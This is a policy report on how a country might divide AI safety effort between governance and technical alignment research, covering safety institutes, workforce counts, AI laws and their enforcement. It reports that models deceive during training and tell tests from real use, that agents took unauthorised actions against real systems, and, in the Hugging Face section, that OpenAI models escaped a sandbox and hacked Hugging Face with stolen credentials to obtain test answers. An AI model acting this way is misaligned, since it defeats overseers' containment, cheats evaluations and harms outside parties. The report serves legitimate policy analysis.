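# Governance or technical alignment research: how a country should divide its AI safety effort

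## What national AI safety capacity is and what has to be divided

National AI safety capacity is the people, institutions, money, computing power and legal powers that a country can use to reduce serious risks from artificial intelligence. The risks come from the most capable general-purpose systems, which write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed, sorts these risks into malicious use, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons; malfunctions, which include people losing control of a system; and systemic effects on jobs and human autonomy.

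Governments, charities and universities in many countries now pay for work on the risks of AI, but few can pay for all of it. One basic choice is between governance work and technical alignment research. Governance work means making, enforcing and advising on laws, standards, policy and international agreements about AI. Technical alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do.

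### What the work consists of

A ministry lawyer drafting a duty on AI companies to report serious incidents has to specify which companies it covers, in words that will still fit when the way of building models changes. The lawyer also has to define an incident, including whether it counts if a model breaks out of a test environment but nobody outside suffers a loss. The draft must also set a deadline, name an office to receive the reports, say who may read them and set a penalty for failing to report. The office could be overwhelmed with trivial reports if the definition of an incident is too loose, or receive none if it is too narrow.

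A second governance job is to read a company's safety framework and decide whether the company's conduct meets the law. In this document, a developer describes how it will manage risks as its models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but most risk management remained voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. Officials in most countries therefore have no such legal requirements to enforce yet.

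On the technical side, an engineer may want to know whether a new training method removes deception from a model. The engineer can take an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and train it to lie in known circumstances, such as by reporting that software passed its checks when it failed. Researchers call a deliberately flawed model like this a model organism. The engineer then applies the new method to one copy, leaves another alone and compares how often each lies, first in situations close to the training examples and then in very different ones. The unfamiliar situations matter more because the method may have taught the model to be honest only where someone corrected it. A low rate of lying can still mislead, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues.

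Another researcher might study how people can supervise an AI system when its work is too long or too difficult to check unaided. In one experiment, researchers plant known errors in a model's answers, give half of the human reviewers an AI assistant, and count the errors that each group catches.

Testing and verification form a middle category between governance and technical alignment research, because a regulator and an alignment researcher can both use the results of a well-made test of a model.

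### Why the two compete

Governance and technical alignment research compete most directly for money. If an institute with a fixed payroll hires another lawyer, it cannot spend that salary on an engineer, and a ministry may well fund both kinds of work from a single budget line.

Competition for people is narrower, because most specialists cannot do both kinds of work. A treaty negotiator cannot run a deception experiment, and most machine-learning engineers would draft a poor statute. Governance organisations badly need the few people who understand both how a model works and how a ministry works. A lawyer deciding what a company should have to report needs an engineer who can tell a sound test for deception from a weak one, but this work takes the engineer away from the laboratory. Governments have begun to look for ways to share such staff. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada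 renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that the two countries would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations between their institutes.

But governance and technical work make each other more valuable. A reporting duty does little good if nobody in the government can interpret the reports, and an engineer with an excellent test may need a law or a company's voluntary cooperation to run it on an unreleased model.

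### How AI safety institutes spread

Most governments have chosen to do this work through an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. The UK and the US set up the first two in November 2023, the same month the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Japan followed in February 2024. By October, *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with some version of one.

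Governments have set up their AI safety institutes in different ways. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, traces the British institute to a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 and ran like a start-up. Singapore gave the role to a research centre dating from 2022, and the European Union gave it to its AI Office, whose original job was to apply the AI Act.

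At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to connect these bodies, and the resulting network began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

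Individual institutes have changed their names too. The British one is now the AI Security Institute. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) announced that the American one would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

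Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI safety and security institute, but its scope is unsettled, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). Choosing its host city is a small version of the choice between governance and technical work. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes what each bidder offers: Berlin is close to the federal ministries, Saarbrücken has a computer science cluster, Darmstadt has engineering and cybersecurity expertise, and Munich has technology companies and researchers. Wählisch thinks the location matters far less than the institute's mandate, its relations with other agencies and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk.

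### Measuring, setting standards and enforcing

A country that funds an institute still has to decide how to split its effort between governance and technical work, because a public body can do at least three different things.

A country can run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. This takes engineers, computing power and access to the models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the American centre this role, as the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

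A country can write standards for how others should test models or manage their risks. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system increases what a person can do. The international network completed its first guidance in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. This work needs technical people who write well and officials who can get ten governments to agree on a text.

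It can also enforce rules, which takes a statute, investigators and lawyers who can defend a decision in court. Very few institutes do this. Iyer, summarising a comparative study by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, notes that the first institutes had very little regulatory authority. CFG found in 2024 that the EU AI Office was the only member of the group with regulatory powers.

Whether one body should do all three is disputed. Institutes without legal powers depend on good relations with companies to get access to their models, and Iyer reports the fear that this closeness will compromise their independence. CFG argues that a body that also enforces the law may find it harder to win the companies' trust. It suggested leaving enforcement to the AI Office and giving risk assessment to a new scientific institution. Its main evidence was that the AI Office had gone more than 104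 days without a head of its AI safety unit or a chief scientist, while the American institute had recruited a head of AI safety within 74 days. That comparison covers only a few months in 2024, and the slow hiring may owe more to the Commission's personnel rules than to its regulatory role. The difference in staffing needs is clearer, since measurement mostly requires engineers and enforcement mostly requires lawyers and investigators.

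### How many people do this work

The field has no official register. The fullest headcount, an organisation-by-organisation count from September 2025, gives about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work, which includes policy research, regulation and advocacy. Comparable estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. On these figures, the technical side doubled in three years and the non-technical side grew fivefold, though a more thorough search may explain part of the rise.

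The totals are approximate. They leave out people who work on safety at organisations without a safety label, and they miss many Chinese groups. The count lists 10 technical workers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but one of its staff would have put the number at about 18. It lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks at issue. The count still gives a sense of scale. The British institute, the EU AI Office and the American centre together make up about 135 of the 1,100, or roughly one in eight. A middle power (a country with real economic or diplomatic weight but no leading AI developer) that created twenty posts would add nearly 2% to the world total.

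No newer count has the same scope, but the field has certainly grown. Research fellowships, short training placements through which many people enter technical work, were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. A rough guess for governance fellowships is a few hundred. If a quarter of the research fellows stayed, the technical field would nearly double from its 2025 size. Many may not find jobs, because there are few experienced researchers to supervise them.

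Counting published papers gives a much larger figure. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that safety research rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (nearly 1,300). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) identified 20,690 authors behind 6,442 papers, but it also counted ethics research, and slightly more of the papers dealt purely with ethics than purely with safety. Most of these authors presumably spend only part of their time on the subject.

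A stricter definition leaves very few people in the field. *PSA*, a June 2026 forum post by two people who work in AI safety, listed those they knew to be working directly on aligning AI far more capable than humans: one research centre, a newly announced group, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. A commenter replied that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work" if the term includes research on supervision, the inner workings of models and how training generalises. The two sides disagree about whether lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones. The broader definition is more practical for a national budget, because nearly everything a university group or public institute could start next year meets it but not the narrow one.

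The other boundary of AI safety is political. Silva objects that the prevailing definition of safety leaves out racial discrimination. Direct harms to society came up in 78% of the ethics papers that Silva classified, but in only 11% of those on safety. The classification relied on titles and abstracts, so it may miss harms discussed later in the papers. A government that counts discrimination among the serious risks will want to put more of its safety effort into auditors and legal work than one that counts only catastrophes.

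### Who does the dividing

Unlike any other funder, a government that funds an institute can pass laws and compel companies to obey them. It also has to answer to voters, and often has to hire its own citizens or people with a security clearance. Its main decisions are the institute's mandate and mix of staff, and both are slow to change.

A philanthropic funder has no legal powers, but it can fund the best alignment group for its money even if that group is in another country. It can also support campaigners who criticise a government's bill, whom that government would be unlikely to fund, and it can direct money to work that states don't already fund. It is often limited more by a shortage of judgement than of money, since only a few dozen people in the world work as grantmakers in AI safety.

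A national community of researchers and advocates has no common budget. It divides its members' careers, through thousands of separate decisions about what to study, whom to mentor and which job to take. These decisions depend heavily on ability and location. A shortage of policy staff is probably not reason enough for a gifted experimentalist who dislikes committee work to move into policy, while a former parliamentary adviser has contacts that a grant could not buy. The community can influence these decisions through advice, training programmes and introductions.

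A government, a foundation and a local AI safety community can face the same facts and rightly choose differently. Suppose a country has a competent regulator and no alignment researchers. The government might hire engineers so that the regulator can check what companies tell it. A foundation there might pay for alignment research abroad, where experienced supervisors already work, and the local community might send its best students to those supervisors.

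### The question is about the next post

Few people propose spending nothing on either side, and asking which kind of work is more important overall gives a funder little guidance. The practical question concerns the marginal return, the extra benefit from the next unit of money or staff given what is already being spent. Write *B(g, t)* for the reduction in serious risk when *g* people do governance work and *t* people do technical work. The funder has to compare

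*B(g + 1, t) − B(g, t)* with *B(g, t + 1) − B(g, t)*.

Nobody can measure *B*, but writing it down guards against some common mistakes. Governance could have done more good than alignment research so far and still be the worse place for the next post, or the reverse. The gain from adding a post in either field also depends on how many posts both fields already have, because the two kinds of work support each other. In an office of forty lawyers, for example, the first engineer may be worth more than the forty-first lawyer.

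A published alignment result is a global public good that any country can use, whoever paid for it, so the relevant *t* is largely the worldwide number of technical workers. Other governments may copy a good statute, but each has to pass and enforce its own, so for much governance work the relevant *g* is the number of people inside one country. The worldwide ratio of roughly six technical workers to five non-technical ones therefore does not show where a particular government should add its next post. A country with no one in its ministries who understands AI is short of governance staff even if the world as a whole has enough.

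France's AI evaluation institute has published advice for evaluators with limited time, money and computing power. According to AISI's summary, evaluators should first settle what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. A funder can apply the same test to a new post in governance or technical alignment research before advertising it.

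## Taking stock of what a country can influence

Before a funder advertises the next post, it needs to know what the country can already affect. It gains little by hiring a lawyer to draft duties for AI developers if the country cannot influence any developer, or an engineer to study large models without the computers to run them. The first step is therefore an inventory of seven items.

| Item | What to measure | Side it favours |
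|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers under the country's jurisdiction | Companies with headquarters there that have trained a model above a stated computing threshold | Mainly governance |
| Market size | The country's share of frontier developers' revenue | Governance |
| Place in the chip supply chain | Share of a vital component, and the years a buyer would need to replace it | Governance |
| Existing regulators | Legal powers over AI companies, and how often officials have used them | Governance, though the next hire may be an engineer |
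| Research talent | People who can lead a safety project and supervise others | Technical |
| Public computing power | Processor-hours that a safety researcher can actually get | Technical |
| Access to models before release | Number of agreements with developers, and what each allows | Testing, which serves both |

### Levers over the companies

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, and whether a country hosts one depends on where the threshold is set. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By outside estimates, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada were both still below it on 30 July 2026.

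This threshold of 10²⁶ operations is crude. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2.788 million processor-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for pretraining its V3 model. Even at the chips' peak speed, that is only about a fifth of the threshold, yet R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, was strong at reasoning. A government that relied on the threshold alone could overlook an important developer in its own country.

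A country that hosts an AI developer has more reason to do governance work, because its laws can apply to a model while the company is still building it. Other countries have to govern models that foreign companies have already built. Hosting a developer also helps technical work, since researchers move between the company and nearby universities.

Countries with large markets have reason to expect developers to listen to them, although experts disagree about how much leverage a large market provides. The best measure would be the share of developers' revenue that comes from each country. Companies rarely publish this, so officials usually use GDP instead, which, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out, does not even show how much a government spends on AI.

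A small country can have a strong position in the chip supply chain. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines chipmakers need for advanced chips. Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon for China, even though China is the largest producer of the raw material. But a country can lose this leverage by using it. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own suppliers. The inventory should therefore record how quickly a buyer could find a substitute. Most of the work is export licensing and diplomacy, so this item favours governance.

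Recent decisions against AI companies are a better measure of a country's regulatory capacity than the number of agencies it has. Across twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies that govern AI had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Most duties fall on the businesses that use AI, so a financial supervisor, for example, may be able to stop a bank from using a model but have no right to see the developer's test results. A regulator with good powers but no technical staff should probably hire an engineer next.

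### Resources for research

Official figures on AI talent are a poor guide to how much alignment research a country could do. Singapore aims to have 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028, but most of them will presumably build or run commercial systems. Prabhakar and colleagues found that sources define AI occupations too differently for their estimates to be combined into one ranking. It would be more useful to list the people in the country who have led a published safety project and would take on a junior researcher. In most countries, someone who knows the field could compile this list in a week.

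Computing power is very unevenly spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. Some governments have still built or bought a useful amount. Japan's ABCI 3.0, which opened in January 2025, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 processors, and India's public computing portal listed more than 38,000 processors by March 2026. The inventory should record the hours open to safety researchers, because a machine can rank high among supercomputers and still be unsuited to AI work or closed to outsiders.

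Agreements that give testers access to a model before release also vary in value. One may give them a few days with the product customers will see, while another gives them weeks with a version that has no safeguards and lets them publish their findings. Most public testers cannot insist on the better terms. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. Testing also requires staff who can contain the systems they test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

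### What a readiness score can show

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) compares 24 countries on some of the same items, using data up to 31 August 2026. It has 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. For each country, researchers searched laws, official websites and other public sources for evidence on 130 yes-or-no points, such as whether it has an AI safety institute. The answers place the country in one of five tiers on each indicator. On laws and policies, a national strategy and a set of ethical principles earn only the second-lowest tier. To reach the second-highest, a country needs at least one AI-specific law, rule or bill, and an authority that has investigated or penalised a particular AI product. The study describes arrangements in the top two tiers as "relatively stable".

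Most of the 24 countries did better on institutions than on technical safety and evaluation. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws and for coordination between agencies. Nearly half had them for safety research, fewer than 40% for adversarial testing and audits, and about a fifth for controls on deployment. Fewer than 30% had them for sharing risk information across borders, and only about a quarter for reporting incidents and near misses. The 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall than the other 11.

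The detailed criteria weaken the case these results seem to make for a typical government to hire engineers next. Four of the six points under controls on deployment concern laws or regulators' decisions, such as whether the state licenses AI systems and whether it has ever suspended one. A country could therefore correct much of its worst "technical" weakness through legislation and regulation. The indicator for safety research is a better guide to technical capacity because it covers research funding and published work.

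The World Internet Conference has its headquarters in Beijing, and its staff wrote the study with researchers from Chinese institutions, including Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Zeng Yi of the Beijing institute, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Qiao Qian led the programme behind it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and the French group SaferAI also contributed. China is one of the 24 countries, so some contributors had a stake in the criteria. However, the study publishes those criteria and gives no country an overall score or rank.

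Its larger limitation is that it scores documents. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a government that publishes little looks worse than an open one with the same arrangements. General cybersecurity and data-protection rules do not count, although many regulators would use those first when an AI system causes harm. A "yes" can also mislead, because an official channel for reporting incidents counts even if nobody reads the reports.

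Prabhakar and colleagues propose a narrower method, which scores only what a country's official policy provides on paper. It has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and economic and social effects. Assessors divide each criterion into smaller questions, score these from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified), and cite the provision behind every score. If *s₁* to *s₅* are the average scores in the five categories, the default total is

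*S* = (*s₁* + *s₂* + *s₃* + *s₄* + *s₅*) / 5.

A country with no safety provisions but full marks in every other category would still score 4.2 out of 5, so Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the category results.

They treat missing evidence more carefully than the World Internet Conference does. An assessor who cannot tell whether a provision exists marks the item "not scorable" and leaves it out of the average. But they have not yet scored a complete national portfolio. Their one worked example, on legal force, gives 5 to the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act, and 2 to Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance. The method also deliberately leaves talent and computing power out of the score. It could help a ministry find gaps in its laws, but it cannot show whether to hire a lawyer or an engineer.

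A government can test itself to learn some of what documents leave out. For example, it could send its agencies a realistic but fictional incident report and see who reads it, what they ask and whether anyone has the authority to act.

### What open-weight models put within reach

Technical researchers can also use open-weight models, which no single country controls. The strongest of these are now only months behind the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers.

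*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind their internal work could be longer.

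Other measures give different figures. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its general index of ability. In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, even by accident, so the public tests may understate the lag.

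Even with a lag of eight months, outside researchers have a great deal to study. With a model's parameters, they can retrain it and examine its internal activity, which an ordinary customer of a closed model cannot fully do. AISI says that some safety research requires this access, including part of its own team's work on model transparency. A university group with no company agreement can therefore test an alignment method on a model about as capable as the best on sale earlier in the year. It still cannot examine a company's unreleased models or find out how the company trained them.

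The short lag also makes public computing power more valuable. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, meaning it has about three trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would take the memory of 22 H200 processors, and retraining the model would take many more processors. Groups with less equipment can work on smaller models, but their results may not carry over to the strongest models.

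Open weights create governance work as well, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and users can strip out its safeguards. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Every country has to prepare for such attacks, whether or not it can influence the developer.

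### Five positions

Together, the seven items put most countries in or near one of five positions. The United States is the clearest example of a host of frontier developers. Its laws could apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google while they are training a model, and it has most of the world's AI computing power. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so much of this influence is unused. One person in the right governance job there could affect models used worldwide, if the political system allows it. The country also has more places for technical researchers to work than any other.

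The EU is a large market, with a GDP of €16.22 trillion in 2024. Of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, it is the only one that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Because that law is already in place, the EU can put extra engineers as well as lawyers to work on enforcing it.

The UK is mainly a research hub. It has several leading universities, the Isambard-AI supercomputer and a state institute that has tested frontier models since 2023. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. Britain has no general AI statute and asks existing regulators to apply non-binding principles. These resources favour technical research and testing, although much governance work also remains because there is no statute.

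Singapore is a wealthy adopter. The government has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years and wants wider use in finance, healthcare and logistics, but its domestic market is small and its AI frameworks are voluntary. It also has strong universities, so it could move towards being a research hub. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a late adopter that manages accidents and misuse well could end up with larger net benefits than the country that built the technology first. That favours governing how hospitals, banks and ministries use AI, though Schwab and colleagues caution that duties on users cannot simply replace duties on developers.

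Ethiopia is probably one of the countries with almost no field, where hardly anyone works on serious AI risks. The evidence is indirect. Ethiopia is in the lowest income group of the 24-country study, it is not one of the ten members of the international network of AI institutes, and no African state helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty. For countries with low readiness, the World Internet Conference suggests starting with institutions, international participation and shared knowledge. A first official who can follow the international discussions and find help abroad would probably achieve more than a lone alignment researcher with no supervisor, though a gifted student could still start alignment research on a small open-weight model.

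## What laws and policy work can change, and from where

One argument for paying for governance first, and so hiring lawyers and officials before researchers, rests on three claims. A country can use safety research done abroad, but it has to write its own laws. Only a state can force a company to disclose what it knows about a model, or keep that model off the market. And a safety method reduces no risk until the companies that build AI adopt it, which they may never do unless somebody makes them.

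### How far the argument holds

A country's laws can affect AI development abroad more easily than the argument assumes. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out. If a European rule leads an American developer to train a model more carefully, the developer will probably sell the same model in Canada and Japan, because a separate version for each market would cost too much. Canadians then benefit from a foreign law, as they do from foreign research. But Canada cannot rely on other countries for work that depends on its own authorities, such as investigating an AI-driven attack on a Canadian hospital or deciding which systems its tax office may buy. This is a reason for Canada to favour that domestic work over another law aimed at foreign developers.

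In principle, a state can compel AI companies to disclose information, although they also disclose a good deal voluntarily. In practice, the state may have to win in court first. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law that makes AI companies reveal their training data, arguing that the law was unconstitutional because it destroyed trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Disclosure laws can also contain large exceptions. California's main law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), lets developers black out parts of the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), they must describe what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.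 A small country that passes a disclosure law should budget for defending it in court.

Voluntary promises have proved weak, which supports the claim about adoption. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But a legislature can only require methods that exist. If it ordered developers to remove all deception from their models, none of them would know how to comply. Some methods can also be used without the developer's help. For example, a bank can use a published technique to monitor the AI agents it has bought.

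By this argument, a country should put governance first only if companies are neglecting useful methods and its law can reach those companies. The second condition is easier to check, because at least four jurisdictions have passed binding rules for the developers of the most capable models.

### Four laws and their record

| Law | Main duties on developers of the most capable models | Maximum fine | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
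|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Formal requests for information; no fines |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, summarise the risks of internal use every three months | $1 million per violation | No announced penalties |
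| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, tell users when they are dealing with AI | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Grace period on fines until at least January 2027 |

The European duties are the most demanding. They fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase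 Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market or fine a company for refusing to answer, according to The Next Web. The EU has been debating a delay to the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

The Commission's AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Companies whose models carry systemic risk had to answer extra questions. More than 30 providers received a request, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary.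 The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so a researcher or official in any country can now send it evidence.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which are described in the State Assembly's analysis as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The public does not see these reports, but the office will begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries by January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026), a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that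 OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act gives developers much less time to report an incident than SB 53 does, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. South Korea's law has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its safety duties start at the same computing threshold as California's. It also requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country, which may matter more than the law's fine because it gives Korean officials someone to question.

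The fines differ so much that they create very different incentives. Suppose that complying with a rule costs a developer *c*, that the fine for breaking it is *F*, and that the chance of having to pay is *p*. A company that cared only about money would comply when

*p* × *F* > *c*.

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion. With a 10% chance of paying it, the expected fine is $150 million, which would justify a large testing team. At the same odds, the expected fine for one violation of SB 53 is $100,000, less than the yearly cost of an engineer, and under the Korean law it is about $2,000. Companies also worry about their reputation and about what a regulator might do next, so a law with a low fine can still be useful, but most of the pressure has to come from something other than the fine.

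So far, the clearest changes are in what developers sign and publish. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, days before the law took effect. It already had a voluntary safety policy, so the law mainly added a penalty for failing to publish such a document or for making false statements about complying with it. Examples of developers training a model differently, delaying it or withholding it because of any of these laws are much harder to find.

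### The Hugging Face break-in

The laws faced their first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated test environment whose only outside link was a service that fetches software packages. According to OpenAI's account, which KQED summarises, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, might be storing the answers to the test, and used stolen credentials and other methods to break into it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

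SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. KQED explains that the duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. California officials therefore cannot know how often similar escapes happen at companies that don't disclose them. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, still considers it strong, and told KQED that it had to be something the governor would sign. The governor had vetoed Wiener's first bill, and signed the second only after legislators softened it under pressure from the industry.

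In Europe, the AI Act may not cover these incidents because the models were still in testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Huxiu's commentary argues that this may put an unreleased model beyond the Act's main duties, even if it is dangerous. But the Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, which suggests that the duties can apply before release, at least for models that a company later sells. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some American states are trying to close the same gap. Illinois, according to Huxiu, has legislation under which developing a model is enough to bring a company within the rules.

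The AI Office still asked OpenAI about the break-in and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had judged the documents that the two companies released voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The European law has thus led to formal questions about an incident that California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report.

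California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned to older laws when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because a breach of another law can support an unfair-competition claim. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while it knew that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

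Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. If Bonta wins, the order could change how a leading developer tests its models, which none of the four AI laws has yet visibly done.

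Few other governments could bring this case, because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and its conversion to a for-profit company was tied to an agreement with Bonta's office. A Danish prosecutor with identical statutes would have neither advantage. Other American states have also acted. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states has demanded more information from the company.

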